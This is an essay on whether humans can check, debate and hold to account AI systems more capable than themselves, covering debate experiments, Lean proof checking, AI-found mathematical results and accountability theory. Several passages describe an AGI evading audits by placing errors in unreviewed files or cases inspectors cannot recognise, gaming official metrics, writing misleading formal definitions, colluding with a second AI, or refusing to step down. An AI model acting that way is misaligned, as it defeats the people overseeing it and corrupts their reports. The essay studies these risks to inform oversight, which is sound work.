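Some of the best results for debate come from experiments in which debaters and judges had almost the same reasoning ability. In Michael and colleagues' study, the same 19 people served as both debaters and judges, so the roles differed only in whether the person had read the story. A judge could have removed that difference by spending an hour with the story.

Carro and colleagues' judges probably faced a wider gap between themselves and the debaters, since Claude Opus 4.5 knew more about the topics and may have been better at arguing. But the questions were about facts that a person could look up and understand in a few minutes. The judges didn't have to follow a long chain of reasoning or grasp a concept new to science, and Carro and colleagues say the task was structurally simple. The debaters' 100-word turns may also have protected the judges, since AI lost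 its lead over champion debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the length and speed of its responses.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave non-experts an unreliable AI assistant for questions that experts could answer. The non-experts did better with the assistant than either did alone. This design, called "sandwiching" because the AI's ability falls between that of novices and experts, lets researchers check the answers, but it only works with an AI that doesn't surpass all human experts.

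The widest directly measured gap in ability was between two AI models. In one of Elasky and colleagues' successful pairings, the debater could solve 62.5 percent of the logic puzzles and the judge only 12.5 percent. The debater's criticism still helped, which is evidence that a judge can use arguments about problems it usually can't solve. But each puzzle fits on a page, and a good debater can point to a particular square where a proposed rule fails. That is easier to check than an objection to a banking law, which might depend on how millions of depositors would behave.

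Some evidence also suggests that debate stops working when the gap in ability is too wide. Elasky and colleagues cite work by Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025), who had weaker AI systems oversee stronger ones in four games. Debate had the highest success rate of the four at a given gap in strength, but in every game overseers succeeded less often as the system they oversaw grew stronger. Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments suggested that debate could even lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters. Gemma's fall to 48 percent fits this pattern. The human judges fit it less well, because they gained from debates with a system that was presumably far ahead of them on these topics. People may have abilities that small models lack, such as noticing when an answer avoids the point, so ranking humans and machines on a single scale could be misleading.

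A harder test would use questions that human judges couldn't answer even with all the sources and a week to study them. Researchers would need another way to know the answers, so they could use mathematical statements that a computer has proved or refuted, or forecasts whose outcomes will be known a year later. They could then keep the judges and questions the same while using more and more capable debaters, trained to win. If the judges' accuracy kept rising, or at least held steady, that would be much better evidence for debate than any of these experiments has provided. If it rose and then fell, the turning point would give a first estimate of how much more capable than its judges a debater can safely be.

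## Which claims can be checked without following the reasoning?

Researchers can test judges on mathematical statements because a computer can establish the right answers, and on forecasts because they can wait for the outcome. People deciding whether to believe an AGI could use the same methods for some of its claims, and then they wouldn't have to judge its arguments.

### From arithmetic to taste

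| How people can check | Example of a claim | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| By computation | 193,707,721 divides 2⁶⁷ − 1 | Doing the division |
| By experiment | This drug shrinks tumors | A clinical trial |
| By later events | Santa Fe will have an eclipse on April 22, 2130 | Looking up on the day |
| Only by judgment | This research proposal is better than that one | What competent people think of it |

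Claims near the top of the table tend to be quicker to check and harder to dispute, but not always. People can check tomorrow's weather forecast long before a ten-year drug trial ends.

An experiment can test a claim about even a subtle skill, such as knowing what to try next, without anyone having to judge the reasoning behind each choice. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed one experiment after another, while a separate coding agent ran them and reported the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was about 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human expert on each problem, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37.

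Later events can be a less impartial check than they seem. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models read research published up to 2025 and propose new projects, then compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models chose similar broad directions but fell far behind in their concrete approaches. However, a brilliant proposal that no human had thought of would also have scored badly, because the next year's papers, unlike an eclipse, depend on what researchers find interesting.

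### How a computer checks a proof

Mathematics is the best case for checking without following the reasoning. No mathematician can verify every result they rely on. *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck." Hardwig's physicists, who relied on colleagues' numbers, had the same problem. Mathematicians can now avoid much of it with a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Lean is the most popular among mathematicians, according to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026).

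Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. The author might first define a number as even if it equals *r* + *r* for some whole number *r*. The author then supposes that *m* = *r* + *r* and *n* = *s* + *s*, and gives *r* + *s* as the number that, added to itself, equals *m* + *n*. To justify this, the author cites facts about rearranging sums that Lean has already checked. A part of Lean called the kernel checks that each fact applies to these expressions and that the last step gives exactly the statement being proved. If the author skips a step, or uses a fact about positive numbers where a number might be zero, the kernel rejects the proof.

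A kernel checks a proof the same way regardless of who wrote it or how they found it, so a mathematician can accept a proof from an AI system they don't trust. Length also matters much less than it does for human checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one kernel can check all 2.5 million lines of Lean's main library of proved results in about 100 seconds. The team of a thousand people checking an AGI's banking argument might have missed that "deposit" changed its meaning partway through. A kernel would treat the two meanings as different terms and reject any step that confused them. But someone would first have to write the banking argument in a formal language, and most of its premises would be about bankers and depositors rather than numbers.

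People still have to trust the kernel. De Moura, who created Lean, published two accounts of kernel bugs in August 2026 and says AI agents have become very effective at finding such weaknesses. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, so several programs can recheck a proof. Claude wrote one of them and proved it consistent, under heavy human supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked that proof. As with Goldman's experts, agreement between kernels is better evidence if their authors worked separately.

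Some checks also require unusual equipment. Anthropic produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that is 13 million lines long. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog, describes how its author tried to check the proof at Anthropic's request and ran out of memory, so Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Popper wanted observations that anyone who took the trouble could repeat, but most people would need to borrow or rent such a computer to repeat this check.

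### What the kernel can't check

A kernel confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement. People have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended.

Xena illustrates this with an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. The attempt is false because it uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made the statement too weak would be worse. If the statement accidentally required *a* to be both larger and smaller than *b*, no numbers would meet the conditions, and Lean would accept a very short proof that had nothing to do with Fermat's theorem.

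Someone could also do this deliberately. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny wrote seven tiny Lean files, five of which appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Automated checks caught some of the tricks, such as adding an unproved assumption. But three files used misleading definitions or types and passed every automated check, including one by a second kernel. Only a person who read the statement and the definitions behind it would notice the problem.

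Reading the statement can be easy or very hard. The Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, takes only a few lines to state using Lean's main library, so an expert can quickly confirm that those lines match what mathematicians mean. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. The Xena post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most exotic of these definitions.

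He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. This makes sense for honest mistakes, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. But an AI system trying to mislead people would choose an error that left the theorem provable.

People may describe a formal statement wrongly even when the statement itself is fine. After Xena's advice, the website behind Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reviewed 26 Lean files that it had called machine-checked. Six kernels each accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site went beyond what the files proved.

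### Seven hundred papers at once

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems. The company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

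About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did. A kernel catches mistakes such as sign errors, which a tired referee can miss. But for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, by the Xena post's count, the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of a conjecture in algebra from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, so no kernel has checked the main theorem. OpenAI never said that the code covered more. The Xena post's author has no reason to think the other results would fail his tests, but in November many of them had not yet been tested.

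That leaves about 400 manuscripts with no code. If each took two weeks to referee, one person would need about 15 years to get through them. Mathematicians can shorten this by having AI write the missing Lean code, and Taylor has published instructions for doing so with an ordinary subscription. They would then need to read the formal statements, which is far less work than reading the proofs.

Some mathematicians resent being given the job. A group that campaigns to protect mathematics from AI complained that nobody had asked for this work and called the release a display of power rather than scholarship, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026). The group wants mathematicians to return to a science centered on human understanding, which a kernel's check doesn't provide.

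### Right, but why?

In July 2026, an AI system helped find a result that people can check without a proof assistant. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns rules that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Mathematicians can calculate a quantity called the Jacobian determinant from such a rule. If the determinant is never zero, the rule sends starting points that are very close together to different places. The conjecture said that the rule must then send all starting points to different places, however far apart they are.

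The counterexample turns three numbers *x*, *y* and *z* into three others:

*A* = (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*B* = *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

*C* = 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. Yet the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone who remembers school algebra can confirm where the points go. For example, at the second point *C* is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2, which is 0. Checking the determinant takes some calculus and a page or so of algebra.

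The mathematician Terence Tao called this an "extremely quick verification" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Tao, 2026), but thought that nobody was likely to find the example by brute force. Three polynomials of this size have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each, and these must be chosen so that all 1,329 possible nonconstant terms in the determinant cancel.

Levent Alpöge announced the map on July 20, crediting Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work that led to the answer. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports an independent check in Isabelle, another proof assistant, dated the same day. So people knew almost immediately that the conjecture was false, but the formula gave them little idea why.

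In his post, Tao looks for an explanation. He starts from the fact that a linear polynomial times a quadratic one gives a cubic. You can split a cubic with three different linear factors into a linear and a quadratic polynomial in three ways, depending on which factor you set aside. This explains why three points end up in the same place. But the argument also needs a certain curved space to be equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao can verify this by calculation, but writes that he has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, explains which combinations of *x*, *y* and *z* appear in the formula, but not why they have those coefficients.

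The conjecture is still open for rules with two numbers instead of three. Someone who fully understood the example might know whether a similar trick would work there, but someone who had only checked the arithmetic wouldn't. Similarly, people who had confirmed that an AGI's plan worked in one country could use it there, but might not be able to tell whether it would work in another.

### Work that people have to grade by hand

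AI systems often do better when their answers are easy to check. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes a study of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra got 98 percent of the final answers right. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the same model scored 65 percent on tasks that the research group Epoch AI does regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The first figure is the share of correct answers and the second is a score against a grading scheme, so the difference is only suggestive.

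Epoch's tasks have no answer key, so people graded the results by hand. In the November round, Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65 percent, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by humans, so Epoch couldn't have relied on them to do the grading.

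This kind of grading works as long as the graders can recognize work better than what the models produce. If a model planned a research project whose merits nobody at Epoch could see, the plan would get a low mark.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to measure judgment. They had experienced researchers score AI safety proposals, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. They kept 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers were confident about which was better. They estimate that another experienced researcher would agree with these choices 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

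The models may well have poor judgment, but the test measures their agreement with human researchers, as Baig and colleagues acknowledge. A model with much better judgment than the researchers would disagree with them whenever they were wrong, and would lose marks for it. The researchers may also have needed more time. A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that they spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the models got too few resources as well.

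Sherburn's finding that a model beat experts at choosing experiments doesn't contradict any of this, because his models worked on problems that someone else had chosen, while TASTE is about which problems are worth working on. Still, we would expect this contrast if developers find it easier to train models on results they can measure. AI systems would then improve fastest where people can check them. Elsewhere they might improve more slowly, but people would also have more trouble noticing if they became very good at the work or at appearing to do it well.

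### Is it fair to roofers?

Open debate is mostly about moral and political claims, which usually combine several kinds of question. Suppose an AGI recommends raising the retirement age from 67 to 69. People can check by computation whether its forecasts follow from its assumptions about wages and birth rates. They can study whether 68-year-old roofers fall more often than younger ones. They could wait to see whether the pension fund runs out of money, although if they adopt the plan, they won't see what would have happened without it. But no calculation or experiment can settle whether it is fair to make roofers, who may die younger, wait as long for a pension as professors do.

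Many political arguments depend on a false or doubtful factual claim, so it is well worth checking the parts that can be checked. People can also look for inconsistencies without having a moral theory of their own. Suppose the AGI defends a single retirement age by saying that everyone should work for the same number of years. A critic could point out that after 45 years of work, a roofer who started at 16 would be 61 and a professor who started at 28 would be 73, so the principle counts against a single retirement age. Finding this inconsistency takes only addition, and it would be a problem however capable the AGI was.

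Most moral criticism can't be settled by arithmetic alone. A critic may object that a principle would justify something terrible, and the AGI may reply that the thing isn't terrible and that people are prejudiced. Such replies have sometimes been right. Many people once thought slavery was acceptable and its opponents were unreasonable. When an AGI's argument conflicts with a firm moral conviction, people can't tell from the conflict alone which is mistaken. An outstanding record in mathematics wouldn't settle it either, because nobody has a list of correct moral answers to test the AGI against.

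Some political questions are partly about what citizens want, such as whether they would rather work two more years or pay higher contributions. Citizens are the best source on what they want, so an AGI that told them they were wrong about it would need a very good explanation.

However, a persuasive AGI could change what they want. Its claim that people preferred a later retirement would become true if it convinced everyone to prefer one, whereas convincing everyone that there would be no eclipse in 2130 would not prevent the eclipse. A government could guard against this to some extent by asking citizens what they wanted before they heard from the AGI, then asking those who changed their minds to say why. Some would be able to cite a fact they had learned, which others could check. If most could say only that the AGI had made a good case, the government would have less reason to treat their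 new opinion as an improvement on the old one.

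## Can people hold to account an agent they cannot follow?

Suppose a government puts an AGI in charge of disability benefits, and it turns down a roofer who says he can no longer climb a ladder. The roofer cannot follow how the AGI compared his medical records with millions of others. He might still get the decision reversed, and voters might get rid of the AGI if it made many such mistakes. Whether people can hold the AGI to account without following its reasoning depends on what accountability requires.

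### What a watchdog has to understand

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor has to tell the forum what it did and why, the forum can question the actor and pass judgment, and the actor may then face consequences. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), Rost calls these three parts transparency, answerability and sanctionability.

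Bovens doesn't think publishing information is enough for accountability, because it may be that nobody examines it. He also thinks an actor is accountable only if its conduct could have consequences, though the body that examines the conduct doesn't have to be the one that imposes them. For example, an ombudsman who exposes a mistake often can't punish anyone, but parliament can put pressure on the minister.

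People can use a lot of information without understanding the AGI's reasons. The agency could publish how many roofers it rejected, how many of them went back to work, and how many won on appeal.

Questioning the AGI is harder. If a committee asks why rejections of roofers doubled in March, the AGI may give an explanation that no member can evaluate. The members would be like Goldman's novice, who can tell how fluently an expert answers but not whether the answer is right.

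Parliament could dismiss the AGI without understanding it, as a patient can leave a bad surgeon without understanding surgery. Parliament could do this only if it could trace the harm to the AGI and the AGI couldn't block the dismissal.

It may also be unclear whom to punish. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to a policy that outsiders can't tell who did what. One company may have built the AGI, another may have supplied the medical records, and a minister may have told the AGI to cut costs. Bovens thinks it is fairest to hold each person responsible for their own contribution, but even the engineers may not know which part of the training made the AGI so hard on roofers. A court can avoid this by fining the company as a whole. That would give the company a reason to look for mistakes, although its staff may be no better than the court at following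 the AGI.

### Rost's six tests

Rost argues that theories of government assume cognitive comparability, meaning that rulers and ruled have roughly equal mental ability. Nobody needed to state this assumption while all rulers were human. To see what happens without it, he imagines an AI system far more capable than any person or institution, with authority over one limited area, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. People can override or dissolve the arrangement, and they must renew it periodically. He assumes that the system is trying to do its job.

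He applies six tests to this system:

| Test | What it asks | Rost's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the justification for its power? | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Non-domination | Can people contest and restrain its power? | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower levels of government can't? | Fails, but institutions might repair this |
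| Resilience | Can the rest of government cope if it breaks down? | Fails, but institutions might repair this |
| Accountability | Must it explain itself and face consequences? | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress |

The system fails on subsidiarity because its powers would tend to grow. Legislatures that saw it do well in one area would give it power in others, and in an emergency it might exceed its mandate and get approval afterward. Rost thinks an independent body that enforced the limits might help. The system also fails on resilience because everything depends on one agent. A government could address this by having several AI systems check one another.

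Rost thinks better institutions won't be enough for legitimacy. He follows the philosopher John Rawls in holding that people in power must justify how they use it with reasons all reasonable citizens could accept. Engineers may eventually be able to display an AGI's reasoning, but citizens still couldn't assess reasoning that is beyond human minds. Deutsch would deny that any reasoning is beyond human minds. Rost concedes that if people only lack the tools to read the AGI's reasoning, the problem is technical. He claims that existing theories don't solve the problems of legitimacy and non-domination, but he doesn't claim that nobody ever could.

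His most useful point is that checks that normally work separately may fail together. If a central bank is secretive about its reasoning, its governor still has to answer to legislators and can lose the job. If an agency faces three independent checks that each miss a given abuse 10 percent of the time, all three will miss it only once in a thousand times. But if all three rely on the same overseers, and the AGI can fool those overseers 10 percent of the time, all three will miss it one time in ten.

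One objection is that Rost took his tests from democratic theory, so a ruler whom citizens can't understand was bound to fail them. He replies that the tests give varied results for existing institutions. This shows that they aren't rigged against everyone, but his definition of a "radical" gap still makes the argument somewhat circular. He calls a gap radical when it is wide enough to degrade the checks that work on human institutions, so it follows almost by definition that those checks work badly across it. The argument doesn't establish how capable an AI system would have to be for the gap to count as radical.

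### Bankers and judges

People already control some institutions whose reasoning they can't follow. Most citizens couldn't set an interest rate, but they can tell something has gone wrong if the central bank promised 2 percent inflation and prices have risen by 9 percent. Legislators question the bank's governor, and they can choose a new one when the term ends or change the bank's mandate. Most people couldn't decide a complicated tax case either, but judges have to publish their reasons, higher courts can overturn them, and a legislature that dislikes the result can usually change the law.

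These cases show that people can control an expert without matching the expert's ability. But they get help from people who can match it. Legislators have staff economists who can tell them whether the governor's excuse is any good, and a lawyer who loses in court can explain to an appeal judge what the first judge got wrong. Rost makes the related point that any sufficiently diligent reader could in principle follow a judge's 200-page opinion. If no human economist could follow an AGI that ran monetary policy, legislators would need another AI system to advise them, and would then have to decide whether to trust that one.

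The inflation figure would still be useful, since anyone can read it, but Rost warns that a very capable agent could influence the measures people use to judge it. An AGI might keep measured inflation at 2 percent by subsidizing the goods in the official price index while everything else became more expensive. A human governor might be tempted to try this too, but other economists would probably notice.

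Rost also says that replacing a central bank's leaders has no analogue when the agent isn't a person. This seems too pessimistic, because companies replace AI models all the time. The greater difficulty may be managing without the AGI once everyone relies on it. If the benefits agency let its human staff go ten years ago, parliament can still switch the AGI off, but nobody will know how to process next month's claims. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue more generally in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that as AI replaces human labor and thought, it can weaken voting, consumer choice and other ways people control their institutions.

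### Patrols and alarms

Overseers have to find out about mistakes before they can punish anyone for them. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways in which the United States Congress does this. In a "police patrol", it inspects an agency's work routinely, looking for problems. With "fire alarms", it sets up rules that let other people complain, and then responds to them. As the Federalist Society's *Oversight or Abdication* describes it, the alarms come from whistleblowers, interest groups, constituents and others who report waste, fraud or abuse. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress prefers alarms and hadn't neglected its duties by doing few patrols. (It does carry out a good deal of oversight that no complaint prompted.)

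Fire alarms should work better than inspections when the agent is far more capable than the people checking it. An inspector who opens the roofer's file has to judge whether the AGI assessed the evidence correctly. The roofer only has to know that he can't climb a ladder, and he knows this better than the AGI does. A doctor can then examine his back. If 4,000 roofers complain in the same month, parliament has good reason to investigate even if it doesn't know what went wrong.

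But people complain only about harms they notice. If the AGI underpays five million claimants by $2 a month, the total is $120 million a year, yet perhaps nobody will write to their representative. A police patrol would do better here, because an inspector with a calculator and the official rates could find the mistake in any file. Patrols can therefore also work despite a capability gap, as long as the inspectors check something simple.

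Alarms also often come from inside an agency, as when a clerk sees something wrong and calls a journalist. If an AGI ran the agency alone, there would be no clerk to do this. The government could ask a second AI system to report problems, but that system might share the first one's blind spots or cooperate with it, as Yudkowsky fears.

Alarms can also come late. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI systems that people can't monitor undermine accountability. One of their examples is an attack by OpenAI's agents on the software service RubyGems in May 2026, which independent researchers traced to the agents only months later.

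Political scientists had a similar argument about human bureaucrats. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes two sides. Some scholars assumed that bureaucrats would use their expertise to mislead legislators, and concluded that delegating to them meant abdicating. Others pointed to how much oversight legislators do and assumed that it was enough. Neither assumption is safe for an AGI. How much oversight achieves depends on how many mistakes it catches and which ones.

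### Three errors in a hundred

Suppose inspectors review a random 5 percent of the AGI's decisions and recognize 60 percent of the errors they see. The chance that they catch any particular error is

0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03

or 3 percent. This sounds hopeless, but if the AGI makes 100 errors, the chance that the inspectors catch at least one is

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

or about 95 percent. They will catch only three on average, but one may be enough to start an investigation that finds many of the others. If the AGI makes a single error that nobody can undo, such as shutting down the only hospital on an island whose doctors then leave for good, it will escape the audit 97 percent of the time.

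The 95 percent figure assumes that the errors are independent and that the AGI doesn't choose where to make them. The result can be very different if either assumption is wrong:

| The AGI's errors | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 100 independent errors | 95% |
| 100 errors of one kind, which inspectors recognize either always or never | 60% |
| 100 errors in cases where inspectors recognize only 5% | 22% |
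| 100 errors in files that the AGI knows nobody will review | 0% |
| One error | 3% |

The second row could describe an honest AGI that misunderstands back injuries. The inspectors will almost certainly see one of its mistakes, but there is a 40 percent chance that they misunderstand back injuries too. We would expect the third and fourth rows from an AGI that wants to avoid detection. The inspectors could prevent the fourth by choosing files only after the AGI has made its decisions, at random if necessary. They can do less about the third, because there the AGI exploits the limits of what they can recognize. These limits may become more important, since *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, found that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

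Inspectors will also sometimes object to decisions that were right. Suppose the AGI makes 10,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong. The inspectors review 500, including about five of the wrong ones, and recognize three of those as wrong. If they also object to 2 percent of the 495 correct decisions, they will raise about ten mistaken objections and three correct ones. The AGI could defend all 13 decisions, and ten of its defenses would be sound. Inspectors who found those ten convincing might well accept its defenses of the three wrong decisions too.

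A government can catch more serious errors by reviewing the most dangerous decisions more often. If someone reviews every irreversible decision, the chance of catching an error in one rises from 3 to 60 percent. With three reviewers whose mistakes are independent, it rises to about 94 percent. But they have to review the decision before it takes effect. Accountability, as Bovens defines it, comes after the fact, so people need a veto to save the island's hospital.

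### Being right and being in charge

An AGI might pass every audit because it made better decisions than people. Some would then conclude that it should be in charge. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund, who calls this inference the "expert/boss fallacy" because knowing better doesn't give anyone the right to rule. A dietitian may know what you should eat, but she has no right to take food out of your supermarket cart.

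Estlund's point means that someone who wants to put an AGI in charge has to offer an argument beyond its record. It doesn't show that an AGI could never have authority. Raz, for example, thinks an authority can be legitimate if it helps people act on reasons they already have.

Courts have faced a small version of this problem. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a program called COMPAS, which predicts whether offenders will commit more crimes, in sentencing, but required warnings about its limitations. Rost thinks the court implicitly accepted Estlund's distinction, because it let the program inform a sentence but not determine it. COMPAS is a simple program, and one study found that it did no better than untrained volunteers, so a judge has little reason to defer to it. Rost doubts that the distinction would last with a much more capable adviser. A judge who had never known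 the adviser to be wrong might sign whatever it recommended, and would then have only formal control over the sentence.

The philosopher Philip Pettit asks whether people can contest the power that someone has over them. A slave with a kind master may do much as he likes, but he is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time and the slave could do nothing about it. Pettit calls this domination. By his standard, even a perfectly benevolent AGI would dominate people who had no effective way to challenge it.

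Rost thinks that people can contest a decision only if they can tell whether it is arbitrary, and that this requires some ability to follow the decision maker. This seems true of some decisions but not all. If the law requires the agency to let claimants see a doctor before rejecting them, the roofer can show that it didn't, and a court can reverse the decision without considering the AGI's reasoning. Such procedural rights are much less impressive than being able to argue with the AGI about medicine, but a large capability gap needn't weaken them as long as the AGI obeys the court.

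In 458 BC, the Romans made Cincinnatus dictator to deal with a military emergency. He did so in sixteen days and resigned, although he could have stayed for six months. Rost notes that Cincinnatus lived among people who expected him to step down and could have made him suffer if he hadn't. An AGI might be able to ignore such pressure. People could rely on it to step down only if it was willing to, or if they had built it so that it couldn't refuse however clever it was. Nobody has shown how to build such a capable system that way. Popper wanted people to be able to remove their rulers without bloodshed. Rulers whom nobody could force out meet this requirement only while they are willing to leave if asked.

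### Who wants to hand over what?

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever give up such control. The Axios report *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) cited people familiar with discussions at Anthropic. They said some employees agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. As Mills describes their reasoning, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person.

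Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that when lives depend on a decision, "we really want to turn it over" to AI, though society would need time to adapt. Amodei had also said that there will be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people make worse decisions. A spokesperson said that Amodei has often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

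Executives at other companies objected to the idea of a handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He says in Castro's Newsweek report, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He opposes letting AI govern society, but thinks it is often desirable to let AI complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes him accusing unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually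 doing anything different in their products". Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his post didn't address his earlier remarks.

The two sides seem to agree about governance. Altman called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", according to Castro, and Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Amodei used the same words about handing governance to AI. It is harder to say where a task ends and governance begins. An AGI that decides disability claims is completing a task, but the roofer might reasonably say that it governs him. Parliament might, for good reasons, give it disability claims this year, pensions next year and taxes the year after, without ever voting on whether AI should govern.

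Some people in the industry expect AI to take increasing control of governments and companies. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called this a "silent consensus" in a lecture covered in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He said people hold this view because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good, and urged his audience to reject it.

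On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that there is reason "to place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", though they also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. If such limits worked, people might never face the radical capability gap that Rost describes. But someone would have to measure the gap and decide how wide is too wide, and METR had reported ten days earlier that AI systems' capabilities were getting harder to measure.

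## What is left of error correction through open debate?

Even if governments limit how capable AI becomes, AGIs could still do most of the criticizing in an open society. They might review scientific papers, attack one another's bills in parliamentary committees and write most of the letters to the editor. What people would lose depends on the purpose criticism serves for them.

Open debate finds errors, which was Popper's main concern. It also gives people grounds to accept decisions they dislike, because they can see that someone raised their objection and how it was answered. Finally, it keeps people practiced in using their own judgment. John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that an opinion nobody contests becomes a "dead dogma", even if it is true, because the people who hold it forget the reasons for it.

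If AGIs raised every serious objection to a banking law and other AGIs answered them, the law might well contain fewer errors than any that humans have written. A depositor who opposed the law might accept it if she could follow the main objections or had good reason to trust the AGIs that raised them. But reading the exchange would give her little practice in judging arguments herself. An AGI could tutor her and ask for her opinion before giving its own, though she might not make the effort if she knew that her objections would never change the law.

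A society could therefore go on finding errors for some time while its citizens got out of practice at doing so themselves. Popper compared institutions to fortresses that need a garrison, which here means the citizens. If the AGIs later began to hide errors instead of reporting them, people would have to find those errors with judgment they had stopped using.

### Sixty hours of work

A counterexample refutes a theory no matter who offers it, so people can benefit from a machine's criticism without trusting the machine. They did so in July 2026 with HAWK, a method of signing digital messages designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, according to *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026).

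Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK that the company's researchers found using Claude Mythos Preview. Birch writes that the model worked largely on its own for about 60 hours and found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics. The attack reduced the work of recovering a secret key from the smallest test version from about 2⁶⁴ operations to about 2³⁸, a factor of roughly 67 million. HAWK's designers confirmed the flaw and withdrew the scheme from consideration as a US standard.

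The designers hadn't found the symmetry, but they could recognize it once the model had. Other people didn't need to understand it to check the attack. Anyone can check a full attack of this kind by running the code and seeing whether it recovers keys and signs messages they choose, according to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog. The same research produced a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, but that claim is harder to check. A formal proof helps, but experts often have to confirm that the theorem expresses the intended claim.

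### Amateurs who beat a champion

People can sometimes produce the counterexample themselves, even against a far more capable system. KataGo is a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97 percent of its games.

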